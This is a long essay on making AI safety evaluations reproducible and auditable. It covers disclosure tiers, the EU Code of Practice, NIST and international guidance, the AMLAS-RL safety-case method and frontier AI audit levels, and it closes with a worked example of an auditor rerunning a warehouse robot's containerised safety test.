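When publishing an evaluation in full would create a real risk, the evaluators use controlled disclosure. They give private access to a confidential panel or to approved independent auditors, and publish a summary that gives reasons for what they left out. Evidence disclosed this way can support a strong but qualified claim.

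Restricted disclosure applies when even confidential review is not feasible, such as for a live test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Those reporting the result explain why nobody can review the evidence, and they may mention the result only as background, not to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "right-scaling" for the rule that people must claim less when their evidence cannot be reviewed.

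Under this rule, if the robot's developer publishes everything, she can claim a violation rate below 1%, and anyone can test that claim. If she shows the policy only to an approved auditor, she can make the same claim but has to say who checked it and under what conditions. If nobody outside the company can check it, she can report that her own test found no violations, but she can't use that result to justify putting the robot among warehouse staff.

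Each claim would also need a scope statement saying which model version the authors tested, in what environment, with what surrounding software, and how uncertain the result is. A language model without its usual safety filters, for example, may behave quite differently from the product that customers use. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so that authors don't declare ordinary material too dangerous to share.

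Under this rule, a developer could never claim in a paper that her model is safe if the relevant tests are too dangerous to share, and such tests often concern the worst harms. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this consequence, although it could be seen as punishing developers for responsible secrecy. In their view, readers learn something about a claim when a developer cannot arrange even a confidential review, and that inability is no reason to exempt the claim. This seems right, since a good reason for keeping evidence secret does not make the evidence stronger.

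A conference may not be able to enforce the rule. The paper's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. UK AISI and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute also published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because parts of the risk assessment were redacted and many of the tests relied on internal methods. But Anthropic made those claims in its own reports, and NeurIPS has no power over those. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but it gives them little reason to delay a release. A customer or regulator who can refuse to accept an unsupported claim has more influence.

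The proposed panel would have five to seven members, drawn from universities and government AI institutes, and would review at most five papers a year in its pilot phase. Members would have to step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years, a strict condition in a field where many experts have worked with the companies they would be reviewing. A single qualified reviewer could replace the panel for material without dangerous content.

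A confidential review can be done without a rerun. In the paper's invented example of a controlled submission, the panel receives all the questions, the judge model's instructions, and the score for each question. It can use these to recount the results and look for bad questions, but it can't tell whether the tested model would give the same answers again. The panel should therefore specify in any public statement which checks its members carried out, so that readers don't assume they reran the evaluation.

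## What current codes, standards and laws ask of evaluation evidence

The EU can fine the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models or have their models taken off the market, and its code of practice requires their safety evaluations to be reproducible. The code does not mention containers, and a developer can meet the requirement without giving anyone a test that they can run. Guidance from the US standards institute, NIST, and from an international network of government institutes is voluntary.

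### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable models on the market, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties are binding, but the Act is vague about how to carry them out.

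The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

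The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. It covers general-purpose models, not finished AI systems, so the developer of the warehouse robot has no duties under it.

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to make their evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The glossary's definition of reproducibility is the usual one, consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. It gives three examples of how a company may show this:

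- successful peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties;
- secure release to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, of adequate amounts of evaluation data and code, along with the methods, the evaluation environment, the computational environment and the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities;
- use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools.

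The glossary joins these examples with "and/or", so a company can choose among them, although some are much stronger evidence than others. An auditor would want to see an independent reproduction. Peer review is weaker, because reviewers often read a paper without running anything. Using public tools is weaker still, because two teams can both use Inspect and get different results if their memory limits or network settings differ.

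The second example comes closest to a containerised protocol, but its wording is ambiguous. It could mean that the company releases the computational environment itself, for instance as a container image, or only documentation of it. If documentation is enough, the company might provide just a list of library versions, and the AI Office would have to rebuild the software from that list. When Malka and colleagues tried rebuilding software environments from Docker build files, they seldom recovered every package version.

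The glossary's examples for internal validity also include repeated runs under different conditions and in different environments, along with large enough samples and measures of statistical power. A company that did all this would find most of the effects of memory, hardware and network access before an auditor did. These practices are also only examples, and Appendix 3 does not apply to every test. Signatories must meet its standard in the full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but not in the lighter checks during development.

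### Reproducible but not portable

The Code's definition closely resembles one in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper addressed partly to the Code's drafters. The paper proposed four requirements for evaluations of general-purpose models, and three of them are the ones in Appendix 3.1. It may well have influenced the drafters, although both definitions also resemble the older one from the National Academies.

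The paper recommends securely releasing the evaluation data, random seeds and code, but only documenting the computational environment, which it describes as the hardware architecture, operating system and library dependencies. If the drafters took their list from this paper, they probably also meant that the environment need only be documented.

The fourth requirement, which the Code leaves out, is portability. Paskov and colleagues define it as the ability of different organisations to run and assess an evaluation consistently and easily on their own hardware. For example, a company might test its agents on an in-house platform that nobody else can install. If a visiting outside expert gets the same result on that platform, the evaluation is reproducible in the Code's sense but not portable, because the AI Office could not run it on its own computers without a lot of engineering work. A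 container image mostly solves the portability problem.

To make evaluations portable, Paskov's group recommends software that is almost "plug and play" and works with any model or agent design. The software should also let one organisation run another's test without either learning the other's secrets. The group mentions METR's and UK AISI's evaluation software, including Inspect, as starting points.

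Portability seems to be the more useful of the two requirements for a regulator. Paskov and colleagues point out that the AI Act names three parties that may run evaluations: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for the Office. The Office and its experts can rerun a provider's test on their own machines only if it works outside the provider's systems. There are still reasons to leave portability out of a code. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back a young field, and they would accept even an evaluation that is not reproducible if the evaluators carefully justify it.

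The paper's main proposal was a taskforce of independent researchers who would keep evaluation standards up to date. The Code has a Signatory Taskforce, but the companies that signed the Code set it up to help them apply the Code consistently.

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, though the Office may accept a short interim version for up to 15 business days. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

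Five samples will catch a fault that affects most of the runs but not a rarer one. In Anthropic's strictest configuration of Terminal-Bench, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The chance that five random samples include at least one such error is

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵ ≈ 26%.

With 50 samples it would be about 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must then provide "a sufficiently large number", so the low minimum matters less if the Office routinely asks.

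Signatories have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code does not require them to keep the evaluation code, container images or full logs for that long. Malka's study suggests that many images will disappear long before then unless someone archives them. If a model causes serious harm in its eighth year, investigators may be able to read a detailed description of the company's tests but be unable to repeat them.

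The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed an assessment, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators should get enough computing power to repeat their runs and, for most kinds of evaluation, at least 20 business days, far longer than outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code forbids companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This partly protects secret questions when an auditor queries a model remotely, but the auditor has to trust the company to comply.

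The outside experts conduct their own evaluations, and the Code does not require them to rerun the developer's. A developer could therefore publish results from its own staff and from outside experts without anyone having repeated either set. If the two sets disagree, readers will not know whether the tests measure different things or one of the teams made a mistake.

The Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, as Paskov and colleagues explain, so the Office does not have to rely on what companies send it. It can also demand more information, request safety measures or the withdrawal of a model, and, in extreme cases, impose fines. In 2024 the Office had not yet decided how it would carry out its evaluations.

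Staffing may limit how often the Commission's AI safety unit checks evaluation results. In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the unit to 100 people. A small team can check many more results if it can start each test with one command.

Everyone else sees at most a summary of the Model Report, which signatories publish only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit on publication because it greatly reduces outside scrutiny. The summary describes the results at a high level, with far too little detail to rerun the evaluations.

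### Voluntary guidance from NIST

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary advice for technical staff at organisations that evaluate language models and agents. The guidance is voluntary. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

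NIST acknowledges in the announcement that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which of its recommendations were already established and which were new. The comment period ended in March 2026, but a guide that the international network of government institutes published in July still linked to the January draft.

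The NIST centre responsible for the draft, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI and the centre developed the benchmark in that report, which has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI keeps the data private, so outsiders can repeat the test only through an arrangement that protects the questions, such as a sealed test site.

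CAISSI's next draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a type of evaluation that cannot be packaged in a container. It is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much a model helps people do something they could not do as well without it. Researchers often measure it by giving a task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model. A second laboratory can reuse the instructions, scoring and software, but it has to recruit new participants, so its study is a replication. Paskov and colleagues probably had such cases in mind when they wrote that reproducibility may not apply to every kind of evaluation.

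### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that a program can score, and it is also voluntary.

Its advice on records is the most specific in any of these documents. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, and the logs of any other language model that does the scoring. They should also record the version of the tested model, its provider, every setting, and the commit hash of the evaluation code. A commit hash identifies one exact version of a program, much as a digest identifies one exact image. But it covers only the files in the code repository, so it contains no information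 about the host. Unless those files include a complete lock file, an auditor with the right commit can still install different libraries.

The guide mentions containers in its glossary entry on sandboxing, which explains that isolating an agent in a container or virtual machine reduces security risks and makes evaluations more portable. It gives no instructions for setting up such a sandbox, and it mostly leaves agent evaluations to other texts, including NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol by METR and two academic papers. An evaluator who wants official advice on configuring a sandbox therefore has to rely on NIST AI 800-2, which is a draft.

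The guide strictly separates the tuning of a test from the final measurement. Evaluators often adjust the prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. The guide suggests dividing the questions into three groups: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. It also tells evaluators to document every change and its effect, which would let an auditor see how many settings they tried.

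This separation makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator reserves 20% of a 500-task benchmark for the final score, that score comes from 100 tasks. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, the standard error rises from about 2.2 percentage points to 4.9. According to the guide, its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

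The guide's advice on detecting degraded models also does not work as written. Providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded form, for example with compressed weights, and the guide recommends checking for this by comparing results on the first group of questions with the developer's published scores. But it suggests only two to five questions for that group. An undegraded model with 80% accuracy would get three or fewer out of five right about 26% of the time, so a poor result on so few questions is almost no evidence of degradation. The tuning questions would work better because there are many more of them.

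### Test evidence for a learned controller

One of the most detailed lists of evidence for systems such as the warehouse robot comes from researchers at the University of York. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases, to reinforcement learning. No law requires the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, but a developer could adopt it or a customer could ask for it.

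AMLAS-RL has six stages, each of which produces documents or results for the safety case. The demonstration uses a wheeled vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium that resembles the robot in the Goal task. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. All positions are random.

| Stage | Evidence | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, collide in at most 10% of missions |
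| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can use | Unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | 1,000 internal trials, then 750 by a separate team |
| 4. Model learning | A development log and internal test results | 60.2% reached the goal, 7.56% collided |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | 60.8% reached the goal from random positions, 57.6% from positions near the obstacle |
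| 6. Model deployment | Results of tests in the complete system, and a log of errors | Not reached |

Stage 3 differs most from ordinary machine learning, where it would produce fixed training and test datasets. Because a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data, the developers write plans instead. But an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they work, so they cannot adjust the policy to the final test. If they pick the best of several policies, the final test also provides a new measurement of the one they picked.

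The verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, a mathematical analysis of every path through a simplified model of the vehicle. The team estimated the model's probabilities from another 5,000 trials. The random trials and the model checking both suggested that the vehicle met its requirements. When it started near the obstacle, however, the vehicle reached the goal less often and spent an average of 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle had failed in this situation and that the team should return to stage 3.

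This is a good argument for targeted tests, since a thousand random trials had not revealed the weakness. The statistics are less convincing, because a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a standard error of 1.5 points and so hardly shows that the true rate is at least 60%. A vehicle with a true rate of 58% would pass such a test about one time in ten, and a vehicle that meets the requirement could easily score 57.6% in 250 trials. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the teams compared the limit with an average, which can be below the limit even when some missions are well above it.

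The paper also shows why an auditor needs the program and the logs as well as a written description. It reports a collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials, which is impossible because it would mean 75.6 collisions. The printed reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so the vehicle gains 10 points when it hits the obstacle. The printed conditions for the model checker mix up the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of its missions. The results suggest that the last two errors are only in the text and that the program was correct. But an auditor who rebuilt the experiment from the printed formula and conditions would train the vehicle to hit the obstacle and then approve it for doing so.

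AMLAS-RL requires a development log that lists the reward function, network design and software libraries. As the paper describes it, the method does not require library versions, training seeds, hardware details or a container image. A developer could add all of these without changing the method's stages. For instance, the verification plan could be a manifest of fixed container images, seeds and pass criteria, which the verification team would keep from the developers until the test.

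### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who it is for | Status | Reruns | Computing environment and containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Commission's powers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding | The AI Office or its experts may evaluate a model themselves | No details for evaluations |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers of such models that sign it | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Independent reproduction is one way to show reproducibility | Releasing the environment, or documentation of it, is another way; no mention of containers |
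| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff who evaluate language models and agents | Voluntary draft | Reproducibility is one of the aims | Discusses sandbox configuration, according to the international network |
| International network's guide | Third-party evaluators | Voluntary | Full logs and settings, so that others can verify the results | Commit hash and model version; containers only in the glossary |
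| AMLAS-RL | Developers of systems that use reinforcement learning | Voluntary research method | A separate team tests the finished policy | Software libraries in the development log; no mention of containers |

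## How an audit could require a containerised protocol

A regulator could require developers to hand over a test that an auditor can run. The EU's code of practice does not require this. An insurer or a large customer could ask for the same in a contract. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide how much to demand for each type of claim and what happens when a rerun fails.

### Where a rerun fits in a larger audit

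*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The auditors would see confidential information, check the company's safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Because audits differ in depth, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

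| Level | Length | Auditor's access | Estimated cost | Possible role of a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Small, since the auditor mostly runs her own tests |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations |
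| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Reruns could start automatically after each change |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | The hardware would also have to prove which model ran |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They explicitly include reruns at AAL-2, but the roles for reruns at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are extrapolations from their descriptions of those levels. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's internal evaluations to verify that staff ran them as described, which should expose cherry-picked results. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models to check that they are the same model.

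The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. A containerised protocol would help standardise methods, because the auditor could start each sampled evaluation without first learning the company's in-house software.

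The auditor should choose the sample at random after the company has submitted all its results. Even then, if four of 40 reported evaluations are wrong, a random sample of ten will include none of the four about 30% of the time.

Even perfect reruns would be only part of an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one, such as an internal model with fewer restrictions. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the results of tests the company selected.

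### Model clauses

The clauses below are an illustration and do not come from any existing law, standard or contract. They build on the robot developer's manifest.

1. Claims covered. The developer lists every measured safety claim that supports a decision to release, sell or keep using the system, and names the decision. The auditor may add claims that the developer has left out.
2. Evidence package. For each claim, the developer submits the manifest, the finished container images, their build files, the scorer's source code, the fixed system or a way to run it, full logs, and a list of all other runs of the same test.
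3. Storage. An archive independent of the developer keeps the package for ten years after release, or for as long as anyone uses the system if that is longer. A custodian whom both sides accept may hold the secret parts. If a necessary part goes missing, the claim lapses.
4. Tolerance. Before the auditor starts, both sides sign the conditions for a pass, a failure and an inconclusive result.
5. Host. The manifest states the required processor, memory, network and isolation settings. The auditor completes a short trial run on her own machine, without the developer's help, before the audit begins.
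6. New runs. The developer obtains a new run after a material change to the system or its place of use, after anyone finds an error in the test, and after an accident that casts doubt on the claim.
7. Failed reruns. If the package does not run, the developer has 20 working days to repair it. If it runs and fails, the developer withdraws the claim and suspends any decision that depends on it. The auditor publishes the finding. Any later attempt uses new seeds and reports the earlier failure.

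Unless the audit requires a developer to list its other runs, the developer can report only the best one without breaking any rule. A developer could still leave bad runs off a required list, and the auditor might never notice. But the omission would breach the requirement, and someone could later prove it from an employee's account or a forgotten log.

The penalty for missing parts follows Brundage and colleagues, who say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial audit standards already allow. They also say that companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded. The auditor should therefore show the robot's developer the logs of a failed rerun before publishing anything, so that the developer can point out mistakes such as a wrong memory limit.

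Another objection to a mandate is that evaluation methods are immature, so a rule could lock in today's poor tests. These clauses avoid part of the problem because they prescribe how a developer hands over a test and leave the choice of test open. But they also give developers a reason to prefer tests that fit in a container over studies with human participants or open-ended attacks by experts. Brundage and colleagues warn that in auditing generally it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". The auditor should therefore accept other evidence when a developer can explain why a test cannot be containerised, and she should be free to add her own tests.

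### How much to demand for which claim

Requiring a full rerun for every number a company publishes would waste money. The duty should depend on how people will use the claim.

| Use of the claim | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It describes a result, and no safety decision depends on it | Recompute the score from the logs | "The robot reached the goal in 94% of our test episodes" |
| It supports a release decision | Rerun the fixed system, including on fresh seeds | "This robot is safe enough to work in your warehouse" |
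| It concerns the training method | Retrain from fresh seeds and test the new policies | "You can retrain the robot for each new warehouse, and it will still avoid hazards" |

A developer might present an important claim as a description to avoid the rerun. Vishwarupe and colleagues faced the same problem with research papers and suggested a rule that would also work well for audits. A benchmark score alone does not fall under their requirement, but it does if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy section uses it to argue that a model is ready for release, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. The rule depends on how others are likely to use the claim, regardless of what the authors intended. Similarly, a success rate in a robot brochure becomes a safety claim once the sales team uses it to argue that a warehouse needs no barriers.

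Scaling the duty also answers much of the objection that a mandate would overburden small developers. For the robot, the auditor might rerun the 200 published episodes and run 1,000 new ones on each of two machines. At DeepMind's simulation speed, these 2,200 episodes would take about 82 minutes. The developer's staff will spend far longer preparing the package, although a regulator could reduce that work by supplying templates and a tested scorer for common tasks.

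Retraining the robot is by far the most expensive duty. A small developer can avoid it by making claims only about the policy she sells. If customers will retrain the robot themselves, she can't narrow her claims this way, and retraining is part of the cost of selling the product.

Agent evaluations can be expensive even without retraining, since a single leaderboard run can use billions of tokens. For a test that large, an auditor could recompute all the scores but rerun only a random sample of tasks, though she would have to accept a wider tolerance.

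### Leaks and outdated images

An archive of robot policies and test questions would attract thieves, and people with access could leak its contents. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who see a language model's probabilities for the next word can work out details of its architecture. Evaluators who test models for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, access to only the files each person needs, and a record of who opened what.

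The archive can also store secret parts encrypted while the custodian keeps the key, so someone who breaks into the archive alone cannot read them. When the auditor needs those parts for a rerun, the two sides can use a sealed test site or one of the other arrangements for secret material.

After a few years, an archived image contains software with known security holes, so an auditor should run it only on an isolated machine. Developers will also have replaced much of that software in the product. The old image is still the right one for checking what the developer claimed at release, but rerunning it provides little evidence about a system that has changed since.

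Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every certificate, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when something material changes. They concede that nobody has agreed on what counts as material for AI. A change in the container image's digest would be a simple trigger for a downgrade, but a very sensitive one, because even a security patch to an unrelated library changes the digest. As a compromise, the developer could rerun the published seeds with the patched image on the same machine. The finding would stand if every log matched the old one; otherwise, the evaluation would need a new run on fresh seeds.

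This doesn't work as well for a hosted language model, because some important changes happen outside any container image the auditor has. A provider can relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues note that such changes can alter the risk even if the model stays the same. The clause on new runs should therefore name these settings, and the provider should report changes to them.

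### The FDA's trial of containers

Drug companies already send programs to a regulator that has to run them. A working group of the R Consortium, which supports the statistical programming language R, tried to make this easier with containers. It sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an interactive application with its data. According to the R Consortium's *R Submission Pilot 4*, FDA staff were to build a container from the supplied files and check that the application worked. The group also supplied a version in WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in a web browser.

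The container version failed at first. *Minutes 2025-07-11* (Nantz, 2025) records that Docker kept crashing on the reviewers' computers. The image also failed to build because some packages would not install and the reviewers could not reach the source of others. Eric Nantz of the drug company Eli Lilly, who led the pilot, had built and run the same application without trouble on Windows virtual machines. The reviewers could not tell what had gone wrong, so they asked for a tutorial on containers.

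By December they had tested the two versions in about 15 computing environments and solved the remaining container problems, which did not seem to come from the pilot's own code. But *Minutes 2025-12-05* (Nantz, 2025) reports that the FDA had meanwhile barred its reviewers from installing Windows Subsystem for Linux, which Docker needs on a Windows computer.

The FDA sent its review letter in May 2026. According to the R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), the letter confirmed that both approaches are technically feasible. But containers still required manual configuration and "may not yet provide the level of robustness required for regulatory submissions". The browser version caused no major problems, although reviewers still had to restore its packages and start a web server.

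Two of the model clauses are based on this experience. The first requires the developer to supply finished images as well as build files, which would have avoided the failed installations. Finished images would not have prevented the crashes or the security ban, so the second requires the auditor to complete a trial run on her own machine. Nantz's tests on a clean Windows machine had not revealed how the FDA's computers would behave. An auditor who does reruns regularly should have a dedicated machine for them, exempt from the rules for office laptops.

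The pilot tested whether reviewers could run an application, so it provides no evidence on whether containers help a regulator catch false results. It also does not show that submissions without containers are easier. In a later pilot without a container, the instructions called for R version 4.4.3, which the reviewers' computers generally did not have. When a reviewer tried version 4.5.0, a package failed to compile because the instructions pointed to tools for the older version.

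The R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked companies to supply equivalent code in SAS, an older commercial statistics package, sometimes because reviewers could not recreate the original R set-up. Typical causes included internal packages that the company had not submitted and scripts that relied on start-up files or network drives. A developer who finds packaging burdensome should compare it with the work of rewriting her analysis for the reviewer.

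### Accredited laboratories

If an audit requires reruns, competent people have to carry them out. Testing laboratories in many fields show their competence through accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* explains that an accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and management, and how the laboratory ensures valid results. A laboratory is accredited for specific tests, so a customer has to check which tests the certificate covers.

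In AI testing, a laboratory's name can suggest more than its accreditation covers. In June 2026, a Polish laboratory announced its accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 in NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026). The accreditation covers security tests for internet-connected consumer products, which are quite different from tests of how an AI system behaves. The French laboratory CLR Labs has obtained the same kind of accreditation for biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. Biometrics testing is closer to AI evaluation, since many biometric systems use machine learning, but recognising faces or fingerprints is still a much narrower task than controlling a robot.

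The nearest precedent for the warehouse robot uses a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection bodies. The US accreditation body ANAB (2026) accredited Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under this standard, and describes it as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. The lab inspects systems that companies build with Nvidia's Halos technology, so Nvidia has a commercial interest in their success. A customer who wants an independent rerun may prefer a different inspector.

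A laboratory accredited for containerised protocols would list reruns of control tasks among its tests. To check its own work, it could regularly run a reference package with a known number of violations. If the count changed after a driver update, the laboratory would find out before it judged a customer's robot. Accreditation would show that the laboratory can run the developer's test properly, but not that the test is a good measure of safety.

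### An auditor examines the robot

Suppose the developer submits her package with the claim that the robot's violation rate is below 1%. The two sides have agreed that the auditor will run 1,000 fresh episodes and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the violation rate. If the whole interval is below 1%, the robot passes. If the whole interval is above 1%, it fails, and anything else is inconclusive. The robot therefore passes this test with up to four violations and fails with 16 or more, while five to 15 is inconclusive. It must also reach the goal in at least 900 episodes.

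The auditor first computes the digests of the images, the policy and the starting states. If any digest does not match the manifest, she stops and asks for the right file. Once they all match, she uses her own scorer to recompute the developer's score from the logged positions of the robot and the hazards.

Next she reruns the 200 published seeds to confirm that the package works and that the policy produces the reported behaviour. If an episode turns out differently, she compares the two logs.

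The auditor then derives the fresh seeds from a public random number, using a formula in the manifest. The number appears only after the developer has submitted the package. This procedure prevents the developer from preparing for the seeds and the auditor from searching for ones that make the robot look bad.

She then repeats the 1,000 episodes on a second machine with a different processor. For a few of them, she also halves the processor time available to the policy. Simulated time stops while the policy calculates, so slowing the policy should not change the results. If it does, the package has a timing fault that she must resolve before she can interpret the results. The results from both machines must meet the agreed conditions for a pass.

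The table shows illustrative results for three robots.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | Match | Match | Match |
| Violations recomputed from the developer's log | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Violations in the rerun of published seeds | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Violations on fresh seeds | 2 of 1,000 | 23 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |
| 90% interval for the violation rate | 0.04–0.6% | 1.6–3.2% | 0.3–1.3% |
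| Violations on the second machine | 3 of 1,000 | 22 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| Fresh episodes that reached the goal | 941 | 962 | 955 |
| Result | Pass | Failure | Inconclusive |

Robot A passes on both machines. The auditor could write the finding like this:

> The policy with digest 9f2c41… entered a hazard in 2 of 1,000 fresh episodes on one machine and in 3 of the same 1,000 on another. These results support the claim that its violation rate is below 1% in the simulated Goal task. The auditor did not examine how closely the simulator resembles a warehouse. This finding no longer applies if the developer changes the policy.

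Robot B reproduces the developer's result exactly on the published seeds, then fails badly on fresh ones. A policy with a violation rate of 2.3% has only about a 1% chance of completing 200 episodes without a violation, so the auditor checks the list of other runs. She finds that the developer tried 40 policies on the same 200 seeds and submitted one that had no violations. Even if all 40 were as unsafe as Robot B, the chance that at least one would finish without a violation is almost one in three. The developer may have been honest, but she used her final test to choose the policy. Under the clause on failed reruns, the developer withdraws the claim and postpones the warehouse trial.

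Fresh seeds work well against tuning on particular episodes, but they do not detect tuning to the task itself. A developer who knows that every episode has eight hazards of the same size can train a robot that copes only with those conditions. The auditor can hold back a few variations, such as larger hazards or starting positions close to a hazard, and report the results on them separately from the rerun. For tests of language models, Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a developer trained a model on the test material.

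Robot C shows why the agreement needs a third outcome. The violation on a published seed came from rounding, since the two logs matched for 612 steps and then differed first in the last decimal place. That one violation disproves a claim of zero violations but is compatible with a rate below 1%. With seven violations on fresh seeds, the true rate could still be on either side of the limit. A fail would be unfair to the developer, because the robot may well meet the limit, but she can't use the result to justify a release either.

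The two sides could agree in advance on one further run of 4,000 fresh episodes on each machine, which the robot would pass if it committed at most 29 violations on each. This second chance increases the risk of a false pass. If the auditor used only one machine, a robot with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would have about a 7% chance of passing one run or the other, compared with 3% for the first run alone. If the further run is also inconclusive, the developer can improve the robot or make a weaker claim.

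### When a rerun gives false confidence

Robot A's pass is only as reliable as the test, because a rerun repeats any fault in the simulator. Recomputing the score from logged positions catches mistakes in the scorer, but does not reveal whether the simulator moves the robot unrealistically.

A small calculation shows how little further reruns help with this. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot is unsafe and a 5% chance that the test has a fault that hides every violation. For simplicity, assume that a sound test always exposes an unsafe robot and always passes a safe one. After a clean rerun, the chance that the robot is unsafe is

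(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 2.1%.

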